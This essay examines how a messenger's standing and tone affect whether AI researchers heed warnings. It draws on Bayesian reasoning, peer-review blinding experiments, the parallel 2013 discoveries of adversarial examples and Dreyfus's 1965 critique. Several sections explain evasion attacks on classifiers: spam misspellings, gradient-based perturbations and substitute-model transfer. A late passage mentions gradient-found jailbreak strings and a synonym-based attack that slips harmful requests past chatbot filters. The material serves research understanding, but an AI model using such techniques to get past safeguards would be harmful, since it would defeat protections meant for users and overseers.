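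Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a method has a serious flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9. A careful messenger would warn with probability 0.8 if the flaw is real and 0.1 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 8, so their warning raises the odds to 8 to 9, or 47 per cent. A habitual alarmist would warn with probability 0.9 if the flaw is real and 0.6 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5, so the same warning from them raises the probability to only 14 per cent. The alarmist is less likely to miss a real flaw, but their warning is weaker evidence because they so often warn when there is no flaw.

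A messenger's fame, manners and qualifications matter in this calculation only if they help the hearer estimate the two probabilities. An alarmed tone justifies some discount if people who sound alarmed raise more false alarms than people who sound calm, but not merely because the hearer finds it unpleasant. The model also quantifies Fricker's complaint. Researchers who mistake the careful messenger for an alarmist, perhaps because both write blogs, assign the warning a probability of 14 per cent when it should be 47 per cent.

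Suppose somebody publishes a demonstration whose result is 50 times more likely if the flaw is real than if it isn't. Sceptics can run the demonstration themselves, so they can multiply their odds that the flaw is real by 50, regardless of who published it.

| | Likelihood ratio of the warning | Before any warning | After the warning | After the warning and a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
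| Careful messenger | 8 | 10% | 47% | 98% |
| Habitual alarmist | 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 89% |
| Gap | | 0 points | 33 points | 9 points |

If researchers discount sources reasonably, who gives a warning should matter most when nobody has demonstrated the failure, and much less once anyone can reproduce it. If they keep ignoring a messenger with low standing long after a clear demonstration that is easy to repeat, prejudice or self-interest is a better explanation than reasonable caution.

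The test has two conditions. First, the demonstration must be strong enough for the claim. The careful messenger's advantage over the alarmist never shrinks when measured in odds. The gap in the table closes only because both probabilities approach 100 per cent. If the researchers had initially given the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance instead of 1 in 10, the warning alone would have brought them to 0.8 per cent if it came from the careful messenger and 0.15 per cent if it came from the alarmist, a gap of less than one point. The demonstration would then have raised those figures to 29 and 7 per cent, a gap of 22 points. When listeners find a claim outlandish, a moderately good demonstration makes the messenger matter more. The demonstration would have to be about a hundred times stronger to reduce the gap to 9 points.

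The other condition is that hearers can check the demonstration without trusting the messenger. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, explain why, using a model like one that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had published in 2003. If the messenger only reports a result ($R$), then the hearer has to allow for the possibility that the messenger is unreliable:

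$$P(R \mid D) = P(R \mid D, \text{reliable})\,P(\text{reliable}) + P(R \mid D, \text{unreliable})\,P(\text{unreliable})$$

The same formula, with $\neg D$ in place of $D$, gives the chance of the report if there is no danger. Suppose the hearer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the messenger is reliable, and that an unreliable one would report a striking result half the time, whether or not the danger is real. Even if a reliable messenger always reports the result when the danger is real and never when it isn't, the chances of the report are 0.8 and 0.2, and the likelihood ratio is 4. That raises the hearer's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to at most 31 per cent, however striking the reported result. Hahn and colleagues call this a "levelling out" effect. Belief in an unpublished experiment that only the messenger has seen therefore still depends mostly on trust in the messenger.

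Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people reason in roughly this way. In one, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short dialogues. In one dialogue, a man says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects, which he read in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced his listener should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, and the source mattered more when there were fifty experiments. This doesn't contradict the test's prediction, because the listener couldn't check the fifty experiments and had to rely on the source for their existence.

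In the other experiment, 120 undergraduates read one of three arguments for an energy drink, which they thought came from either the email or a consumer watchdog. With middling evidence (endorsements from sportspeople), the watchdog changed their minds significantly more than the email did. With strong evidence (figures from scientific tests) or very weak evidence (the bubbles tingle), the source made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the messenger matters most when the evidence is middling, but with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The students also couldn't check the test figures, which suggests that precise numbers may impress people more than they should.

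People also revise their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim is, as experiments in *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content* found. This is reasonable up to a point, because unreliable people do make more surprising claims. But it means that someone who warns of an unfamiliar danger can lose credibility just by giving the warning, before anyone has checked it.

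### Ten voices and small chances

Suppose that ten alarmists give the same warning. If they had reached their opinions independently, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would take the researchers from 10 per cent to 86. Ten people from one camp, who have read the same essays and talk mainly to each other, are worth much less than that. Goldman makes the point with a guru and his slavish followers. Once a hearer has counted the guru's opinion, a follower adds something only if

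$$P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru believes it, and it is true}) > P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru believes it, and it is false})$$

A follower who always agrees with a guru is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a warning repeated by nine such followers is no stronger evidence than the guru's warning alone. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40 per cent of the time, if that rate is the same when the guru is wrong. People who learned of an idea from someone else can still add evidence if they looked for objections that the first person hadn't considered and would have changed their minds on finding a good one.

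Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If people tend to choose leaders with good records, a large following is some evidence about the leader, especially for a hearer who knows nothing else about him, but this is still no reason to count each follower at full weight.

The same argument applies to people who dismiss a warning. Ten professors who trained in the same tradition and dismiss it for the same reason aren't ten independent judges. Whether someone cites the many people who signed a warning or the many researchers who stayed silent, a hearer should ask how many of them have examined the question for themselves.

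A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. If a precaution would certainly prevent the harm, it is worth taking when the expected loss is greater than the cost. The loss therefore has to be about seven times the cost if the probability of harm is 14 per cent, but only about twice the cost if it is 47 per cent. The alarmist's poor record matters a lot when a company is deciding whether to spend a million dollars to avoid a three-million-dollar loss, and hardly at all if the possible loss is a hundred times the cost. Responses that take little time, such as spending an hour reading the paper, are justified at even lower probabilities.

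This reasoning becomes unreliable when the probability is very small, because anyone could then demand action by describing a large enough disaster, and nobody can take every precaution that alarmists propose. But 14 per cent isn't very small, and most people would leave a building if they thought there was a 14 per cent chance that it was on fire.

### The same work under different names

A reader of Gates and Burns's survey wanted to see an experiment in which researchers judge the same text under different names. Journals and conferences have run similar experiments. They used ordinary papers rather than warnings, but they measured how much scientists discount a text because of the name on it.

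In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested the Matthew effect with a finance paper by two members of their team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. Each received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or no author.

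| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone read the same data and conclusions. The name had a smaller effect on whether people were willing to review the paper. Among those who replied, 39 per cent accepted when the invitation named Smith, 31 per cent when it named no author and 29 per cent when it named Inoua. The last two figures are too close to count as a difference.

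These are large effects, but they don't prove that the reviewers were unreasonable. As Merton pointed out, a good record is some guide to the quality of the next paper, and a reviewer who can't repeat the analysis has some reason to use it. The reviewers who weren't shown an author's name split almost evenly on whether to reject the paper, so it was a borderline case, where the Bayesian account predicts that a name will matter most. The experiment can't show whether Smith's name would have got a plainly bad paper accepted, or whether Inoua's would have got a paper rejected when reviewers could reproduce its main result in five minutes. But the reviewers had the whole manuscript, and it is hard to believe that a name should have counted for so much.

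Huber and colleagues used one paper, one pair of names and one journal, and the reviewers knew that their reports were part of a study, though not what it was testing. Some of the penalty could also come from the kind of prejudice that Fricker describes rather than from Inoua's lesser fame, because "Vernon Smith" is a recognisably English name and "Sabiou Inoua" isn't. The penalty weakened in more realistic conditions, though Smith's advantage remained. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that already named Inoua were kinder to the paper, and the difference between their recommendations and those of reviewers who saw no author's name was no longer statistically significant.

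An experiment in computer science covered many more papers. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into a single-blind group, who could see who had written each paper, and a double-blind group, who couldn't. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although a few reviews never arrived. Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind scores as a measure of a paper's quality, then tested what else predicted a favourable single-blind review.

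A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A famous author would therefore raise a 30 per cent chance of a favourable review to about 41 per cent. The equivalent multiplier for Smith's name in the finance experiment, compared with no name, is about 3.2. Tomkins and colleagues converted three earlier results to the same scale and got multipliers between 3 and 5, so fame had an unusually small effect at this conference.

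Even these smaller figures may be too high. Scores from two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors do write better papers, the scores will have missed some of that difference, and the analysis will have counted it as an effect of fame. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see the names bid more often for papers from top institutions, so the two groups read slightly different mixes of papers. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that names may help reviewers make better judgments overall, but they still recommended double-blind review because an unknown author whose work is equally good may have less chance of acceptance.

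Newer evidence also points to a real but moderate effect. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. Blinded and unblinded reviewers agreed on only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers are so inconsistent. This inconsistency makes individual rejections hard to interpret. In a notorious study that Tomkins and colleagues describe, two psychologists resubmitted published articles under invented names and institutions, and journals rejected eight of the nine that went through full review. But when NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some papers to two committees in parallel, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers the first had chosen, so some of the psychologists'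 articles would probably have been rejected even under their real authors' names.

Outsiders may also find it harder to publish. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading computer science conferences, covering 21,535 articles, and found that newcomers to a conference published less there when reviewers could see authors' names. The comparison adjusts for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

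The most direct evidence from machine learning comes from ICLR, another leading conference, which switched from single-blind to double-blind review. According to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), hiding the names reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers of the same paper disagreed more than before. One explanation is that reviewers had been relying partly on the names. If so, some of their earlier agreement came from a shared opinion of the authors, and three favourable reviews of a famous person's paper were weaker evidence of its quality than three independent reviews would have been.

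## Adversarial examples: the same weakness reported by two communities

The reviewing experiments changed the name on a manuscript but not the text. Nobody has done this with a warning about AI, but the history of adversarial examples comes fairly close. In the last four months of 2013, two groups published ways to fool neural networks with small, calculated changes to their inputs. One group came from computer security, and its lead author, Battista Biggio, worked at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia. The other group's lead author, Christian Szegedy, worked at Google. Merton had proposed looking for independent discoveries by scientists of different rank, and this pair is about the best example in AI. Deep-learning researchers took up the subject after the Google paper, and many came to regard that paper as the start of the field.

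### Spam and malware, 2004 to 2013

Spammers adapt to the filters meant to stop them, but machine-learning researchers usually assume that the source of their data doesn't react to their work. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington wrote that researchers had paid little attention to adversaries who alter data to defeat a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). They treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer.

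The filters of the time mostly added up evidence word by word. If $x_i$ is 1 when word $i$ appears in a message and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is that word's weight, then the filter blocks the message when

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0$$

In a keynote in October 2025, Biggio gave an example of how a spammer can get past a filter. An email that begins "Start 2007 with a bang!" scores +6, with 2 points for "start" and 1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year". The spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng" instead, which the filter doesn't recognise, and the score drops to +3. The spammer then adds "campus", which has a weight of −4 because it is typical of legitimate mail. The score falls to −1, and the message gets through.

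Each change costs the spammer money, since a garbled advertisement sells less. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the cheapest set of changes that would get a message past the filter, then built a filter that accounted for those changes. In their experiments, this filter could do far better than an ordinary one, although they assumed that each side knew everything about the other.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer can see inside the filter. Their spammer can only send test messages and watch which ones are blocked. They proved that finding out which words matter to the filter can be computationally intractable, but that the spammer doesn't need to know. With a manageable number of test messages, the spammer can find one that gets through and needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, so keeping a filter secret is weak protection.

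Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley (2006) then widened the question from spam to machine learning in general. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, they classified attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system, whether the target is one particular input or any input, and whether the aim is to get something past the system or to make it unusable. Their definition of a learning system explicitly included neural networks, although they didn't attack any, and they described the defences they proposed as speculative.

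These early messengers weren't obscure, and they addressed machine-learning researchers as well as security specialists. In 2007 they held a workshop at NIPS, where deep-learning researchers later published some of their best-known results. Barreno and colleagues published a longer version of their taxonomy in the journal *Machine Learning*. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, who included people at Intel, Microsoft Research and Berkeley, expanded a 2010 workshop talk into a paper that called adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study". Good institutions and respectable venues weren't enough to make deep-learning researchers heed the warning. In 2007 there were few such researchers, and they had no widely used systems to worry about.

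Security researchers had also reassured themselves. Early work on evading trained classifiers covered only linear ones, which add up weighted features as the spam filter does, and others with a similarly simple boundary between the two categories. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files. Their attack worked half the time on a linear version of the detector but on only 0.025 per cent of files when the detector was nonlinear. They guessed that the nonlinear detector was robust because an attacker would find its calculations hard to invert, but *Wild Patterns* explains that they had tested it with an attack suited to linear classifiers.

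Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed one for nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a detector gives each file $x$ a score $g(x)$ and flags the file when the score is positive. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker looks for the file with the lowest score among those that are close enough to the original:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

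Here $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the file, and $d_{\max}$ is the most they can change it. To find such a file, the attacker calculates the gradient of $g$, which measures how the score responds to a small change in each feature. They take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeat.

Biggio and colleagues first used this to make a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They then attacked PDF detectors, including small neural networks, under the realistic restriction that the attacker could add content to a file but not remove any. The attacker didn't need access to the detector, because files altered to fool a substitute trained on similar files would often fool the real detector too.

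Šrndić and Laskov were co-authors of this paper. In 2014 they used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable, contrary to what they had supposed a year earlier. People rarely accept a warning so quickly when it contradicts their own published result. A demonstration seems to have persuaded them, though working with the people who produced it must have helped.

### Photographs, 2013 to 2014

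Szegedy's group had no attacker in mind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn. Half of their paper concerns a different question, whether individual artificial neurons have recognisable meanings. For the other half, they took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

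$$\min_r \; \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

According to *Wild Patterns*, the researchers expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background, but they could barely see any change. Their most striking pictures fooled AlexNet, whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest had set off the deep-learning boom. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich, though the average alteration was less than 1 per cent of the range from black to white. Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers, had helped to build AlexNet.

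Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, about sixteen times as large as the adversarial changes, which made the digits almost illegible to people. A network still classified half of them correctly, but it got every adversarial digit wrong, so the weakness had little to do with ordinary image quality. The adversarial changes also worked on other networks. When the changes were enlarged slightly, digits designed to fool one network also fooled a network trained on entirely different examples 43 per cent of the time. Random noise of the same size did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

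A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation. Many people had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the opposite, that the networks behave too much like linear classifiers. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ receives $x + \eta$ instead of $x$, its score changes by $w^\top \eta$. An attacker who may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ does best to push every one of them in the direction of its weight, $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the score then changes by

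$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon m n$$

With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 1 and a limit of 0.01 on each change, the score moves by 10, although no single input changes noticeably. Photographs have many thousands of inputs, so the effect can be much larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea to build a fast attack on deep networks. The attacker calculates the gradient of the network's error, instead of its score, just once, and moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction that increases the error. Szegedy's method had needed a slow search for each image, but now anyone with a trained network could make adversarial examples in moments. When a weakness is this easy to demonstrate, it should matter less who reports it. The attack also worked on simple linear models. One that distinguished 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent of the altered ones.

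About ten years earlier, Dalvi, Lowd and their colleagues had shown that attackers could fool linear classifiers. Spammers misspell the words with the largest weights for much the same reason that the new attack follows the sign of each weight. But neither *Intriguing properties*, which lists 13 references, nor *Explaining and Harnessing*, which lists 19, cites any of the security papers.

### The dispute over the start date

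Biggio and his Cagliari colleague Fabio Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* partly to correct what they called the "primary misconception" that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, the year Szegedy's group presented its paper at a conference. They named a dozen or so recent papers, from both computer security and computer vision, that implied this date. They also complained that researchers were rediscovering known results. For example, they considered the use of a substitute model to break a defence called distillation essentially the same idea as their own earlier attack, which worked without access to the detector. Another rediscovery was the method of taking repeated small steps along the gradient while staying within a limit.

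They are right about the date, and their complaint about rediscovery is mostly fair. But they were also defending their own priority, and some of the Cagliari group's later claims go too far. *AI Security and Safety* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides about the laboratory's work, places its 2013 attack "one year before adversarial examples", but the September conference came only about three months before the December preprint. The slides also credit the group with first discovering and systematising attacks on machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with the credit *Wild Patterns* gives to Dalvi in 2004 and Barreno in 2006.

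Szegedy and colleagues also reported some new results. They were the first to show that changes too small to see could fool the best image-recognition networks, and they tested more thoroughly than anyone before them whether the same changes fooled other networks. They coined the term "adversarial examples", where security researchers had talked about "evasion", so anyone who searched for the new term would have found little from before 2013.

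Szegedy's group probably did not discount the earlier work because of who had done it. The work's absence from the reference lists suggests that they didn't know about it. Biggio and Roli themselves call the two discoveries parallel, and they mention that Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both of the Google papers, explained the two groups' different starting points in a popular talk. Reputation could still have mattered earlier, if deep-learning researchers didn't read security papers because they didn't expect to learn anything from them.

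### Why the second report spread

The two 2013 papers used similar mathematics, and neither had an alarmed or hostile tone, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of tone. They also differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test the effect of reputation.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First public | September 2013 | December 2013 |
| Where the authors worked | Universities of Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen | Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal |
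| Purpose | Testing the security of detectors | Understanding what networks learn |
| Main targets | Support vector machines (a standard classifier of the 2000s) and small neural networks | AlexNet and other deep networks, plus simpler models |
| What the attack looks for | The most confident mistake within a limit on changes | The smallest change that causes a mistake |
| What a reader sees | A PDF file that gets past a detector | An ordinary photograph that a network calls an ostrich |

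The second paper may have succeeded because of its authors' standing. Google was a leading centre of deep learning, and the acknowledgements of *Explaining and Harnessing* thank Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever and Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers. People in the field would have read a paper by this group on any subject.

Another is surprise. People expect criminals to disguise malicious files, but most don't expect a system that recognises objects to label a photograph an ostrich when the picture looks unchanged. The result also struck researchers outside deep learning. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the Szegedy paper to a reading group in November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he describes it as the first paper on what people now call adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples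 in Machine Learning* (2018), he calls the phenomenon the most interesting thing to come out of the revival of neural networks. As a statistician with no stake in deep learning, he had little reason to be impressed by the names on the paper.

A duller possibility is that deep learning was growing so fast that everything relevant to it gained citations. If a field publishes ten times as many papers and one in twenty of them cites a particular work, that work's yearly citations also rise tenfold, although researchers are no more interested in it than before. Raw citation counts for the two papers, even year by year, therefore can't settle the matter. A better measure for a paper $p$ in year $t$ would be a share:

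$$s_p(t) = \frac{\text{papers on fooling image classifiers in year } t \text{ that cite } p}{\text{all papers on fooling image classifiers in year } t}$$

As the field grows, both the numerator and denominator of this fraction rise. If Szegedy's share were far above Biggio's among papers published in 2015, growth alone couldn't explain the gap. The same calculation for malware papers would show whether security researchers also preferred the Google paper, even though they had an earlier one on their own subject.

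Even then, the gap could reflect either the researchers' standing or how surprising their findings were. Separating the two would require comparing equally surprising findings from people of different standing, and findings of different interest from the same people. *Intriguing properties* allows the second comparison, because its two halves have the same authors, date and venue. The half about adversarial examples led to far more follow-up papers than the half about individual neurons, so the authors' names can't have been enough on their own.

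The other comparison has at least one candidate, a December 2014 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming and Cornell. It presented images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that deep networks confidently label as familiar objects. Wyoming has far less prestige in AI than Google, but Goodfellow and colleagues answered the paper at length in an appendix, and Shalizi lists it with Szegedy's as one of the two most important on the subject. Surprising images seem to have been enough to get these researchers a hearing, although all three already worked on neural networks and so were insiders.

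The type of system attacked probably mattered as much as how surprising the result was. Goodfellow and colleagues complained in 2014 that people often treated adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers had the same problem. Readers still concentrated on deep networks, even though this correction came from the Google group. The group's reputation does not easily explain that focus, but it makes sense if researchers care most about flaws in the systems they are currently building. This would also make their neglect of the earlier warning seem more reasonable. Deep-learning researchers ignored attacks on spam filters for years, but only three months passed between the first gradient attack on a small neural network and the images that a deep network misclassified as ostriches, so they did not spend long ignoring a clear demonstration on their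 own systems.

Standing may better explain who got the credit. By 2017 the earlier papers were easy to find, yet many authors still traced the work back only to 2014. But researchers also tend to copy references from papers they have just read, so an early omission can persist without anyone judging the omitted authors. Biggio was still correcting the date in his 2025 keynote, where one slide is headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

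### How far researchers and companies heeded it

The warning led to a lot of research. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on the subject in the two years before they wrote, and Carlini's list passed 1,000 papers about two years later. The problem suited academics because every new defence gave other researchers something to break, and they could score the results.

The Cagliari group also won recognition. In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, gave its Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Laskov. That paper is about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, so the prize doesn't settle the argument over adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns* won a best-paper award and a medal from the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2021. Demontis and colleagues put the wider laboratory's funding over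 ten years at more than 3 million euros, about half of it from the European Union. The early messengers therefore gained respect and money, although newcomers often read someone else's paper first.

Defences have been much less successful. Goodfellow and colleagues got a promising result in 2014 by training a network on adversarial examples, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. But a defence that stops one attack may fail against a better one, as the nonlinear PDF detector did. Demontis and colleagues describe four published defences whose inventors had tested them with attacks that didn't work properly. The defences' accuracy under attack had originally appeared to be 58, 94, 38 and 35 per cent. After the group corrected mistakes in the attacks or adapted them to the defence, the figures fell to 6, 0, 9 and 0 per cent.

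Commercial products have had similar trouble. In work from 2021 that Biggio describes in the keynote, his group hid malicious Windows programs from detectors by inserting pieces of harmless ones, and was surprised that this also fooled some commercial antivirus products. Biggio judged in 2025 that there had been "still small progress after 20+ years", partly because defences are so hard to test reliably. Most of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed had little or no protection, and this evidence suggests that few effective products were available to them.

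Progress is possible when the attacker has little freedom. The keynote includes a 2025 study of web firewalls that block malicious database commands. Training the firewall on adversarial commands raised its robustness from 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The attacker has to write a command that the database will still execute, and the firewall uses relatively few features.

Language models are a much harder case, because their users can type almost anything. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings of characters that made chatbots comply with harmful requests when added to them. Filters can catch these strings because they look like gibberish. Biggio's group has since developed an attack that gets past such filters by replacing words with natural-sounding synonyms until the model treats the request as harmless. The attack needs access to the model's internal calculations,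 which outsiders have for open-weight models but not for most commercial ones. Biggio also pointed out that companies are now deploying AI agents, which can act on the instructions they receive. A successful attack on an agent could do more damage than one that causes a photograph to be mislabelled.

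## Whether a harsh tone costs a critic a hearing

The two 2013 papers on fooling neural networks were both polite, so we need another case to see how researchers respond to rudeness. The most famous rude warning in AI came from Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then one of the main centres of AI research. In 1965 Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired Dreyfus for the summer to write about the field, expecting him to be an impartial critic. Armer found the result so scathing that he delayed publishing it, but he eventually decided that disliking its conclusion didn't justify withholding it.

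### Dreyfus and the alchemists

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) begins with forecasts that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, made in 1957. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Dreyfus hoped that the field would meet in November 1967 to compare these forecasts with what had been achieved.

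Dreyfus then examined the supposed progress. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The program had proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had described their chess program as good in the opening, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus called such publicity "intellectual smog" and said it reminded him of a mythical beast that secretes the fog it needs to breathe.

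Dreyfus made a serious argument along with the mockery. He saw quick early success and then a stall in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He blamed the stall on the way digital computers handle information, in separate, unambiguous pieces, which he thought people often don't do. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and focuses on the area worth examining. People can also tell what is essential to a problem before they start solving it, and they make a concept only as precise as the situation requires.

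Dreyfus's example of the last ability was "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a capture would allow a forced mate, and some of these conditions depend on whether other pieces are in danger. He argued that a programmer must either cut the definition short, which makes the program play crudely, or include every condition, which sends it into an endless loop.

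He concluded that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks such as checkers, but chess only to a small extent and everyday language not at all. He wrote that optimism in the face of the recent difficulties "borders on self-delusion". He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had been so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to make gold as well. He also compared them to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and resents anyone who shakes the tree and tells him to come down.

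Simon's forecasts failed, and hand-written rules turned out to be a poor way to get computers to understand language or recognise objects. But Dreyfus's claims about limits failed too. The digital computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Digital computers now translate between languages and recognise distorted images, both of which Dreyfus had classed as beyond any digital program.

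Dreyfus came close to anticipating why when he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who guessed that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a trained neural network. Dreyfus took it to mean that researchers would need a machine entirely unlike a digital computer, but neural networks run as software on digital computers.

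### How AI researchers replied

The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT and later Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complained about "abusively written charges" against Simon, but his own tone was harsh too. He subtitled the memo "A Budget of Fallacies" and wrote that his maiden aunt Agatha held the same conclusions as Dreyfus and expressed them just as well. He also suggested that universities were cowardly to hire phenomenologists (philosophers who study the structure of experience, as Dreyfus did) to reassure people about computers.

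Papert still answered Dreyfus's arguments at length. He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had treated as one: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what researchers had already achieved. He thought the first was useless unless somebody could say where the limit was. He denied the second, and compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes but their successors worked on specialised problems. He argued that an amateur who judges the field by its finished products will mistake this specialisation for stagnation.

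Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade". Even if existing machines couldn't do a task, Papert wrote, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. This objection has held up well, since much of the later progress in chess and language depended on far more computing power.

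On other points Papert was too generous to his own side. He called Simon's papers "models of clarity and thoughtful self-criticism" and thought it was easier to accuse the leaders of AI of underestimating their achievements than of overestimating them. But Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and no computer was close when that deadline passed, two months before the date on the memo.

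Papert had also arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost, and a bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery announced that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had not said computers would never play chess. He had written, though, that refining the usual kind of chess program would eventually run into fundamental limits.

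Other replies dealt less with the argument. Simon resented seeing the RAND name on "that garbage". When Dreyfus published his protest about chess, Simon answered that those "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and advised him to recover his sense of humour. Marvin Minsky said of Dreyfus and other philosophical critics that "they misunderstand, and should be ignored". Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public because he thought the others were being childish.

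### Would a milder Dreyfus have been heeded?

The historian Daniel Crevier thought time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments perceptive, and that researchers might have taken the constructive steps those comments suggested much earlier if he had been less aggressive. Pamela McCorduck agreed that his derision had alienated anyone he might have enlightened. But she thought the field's later progress came piecemeal, from work on hard practical problems, and "owes nothing to Dreyfus".

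These judgments are compatible, because Crevier is guessing about what would have happened and McCorduck is describing what did. But Crevier's guess is hard to support, because *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* contains few constructive steps that anyone could have taken. Dreyfus recommended non-digital machines for the long run, but nobody knew how to build them. His short-run recommendation was to combine human judgment with the computer's fast calculation, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Anthony Oettinger and John Pierce had already proposed, as he acknowledged.

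People with better standing than Dreyfus were therefore giving a milder version of part of his warning. Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation himself, and in a survey that Dreyfus quotes, he called the early belief that a working system was close an illusion. In 1966 a government committee chaired by Pierce found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding for it collapsed. This is the highest grade of heeding, and it came within about a year of Dreyfus's paper. It supports Crevier's view that measured critics do better, but the sponsors had also spent about 16 million dollars on translation and could see for themselves that the output was poor.

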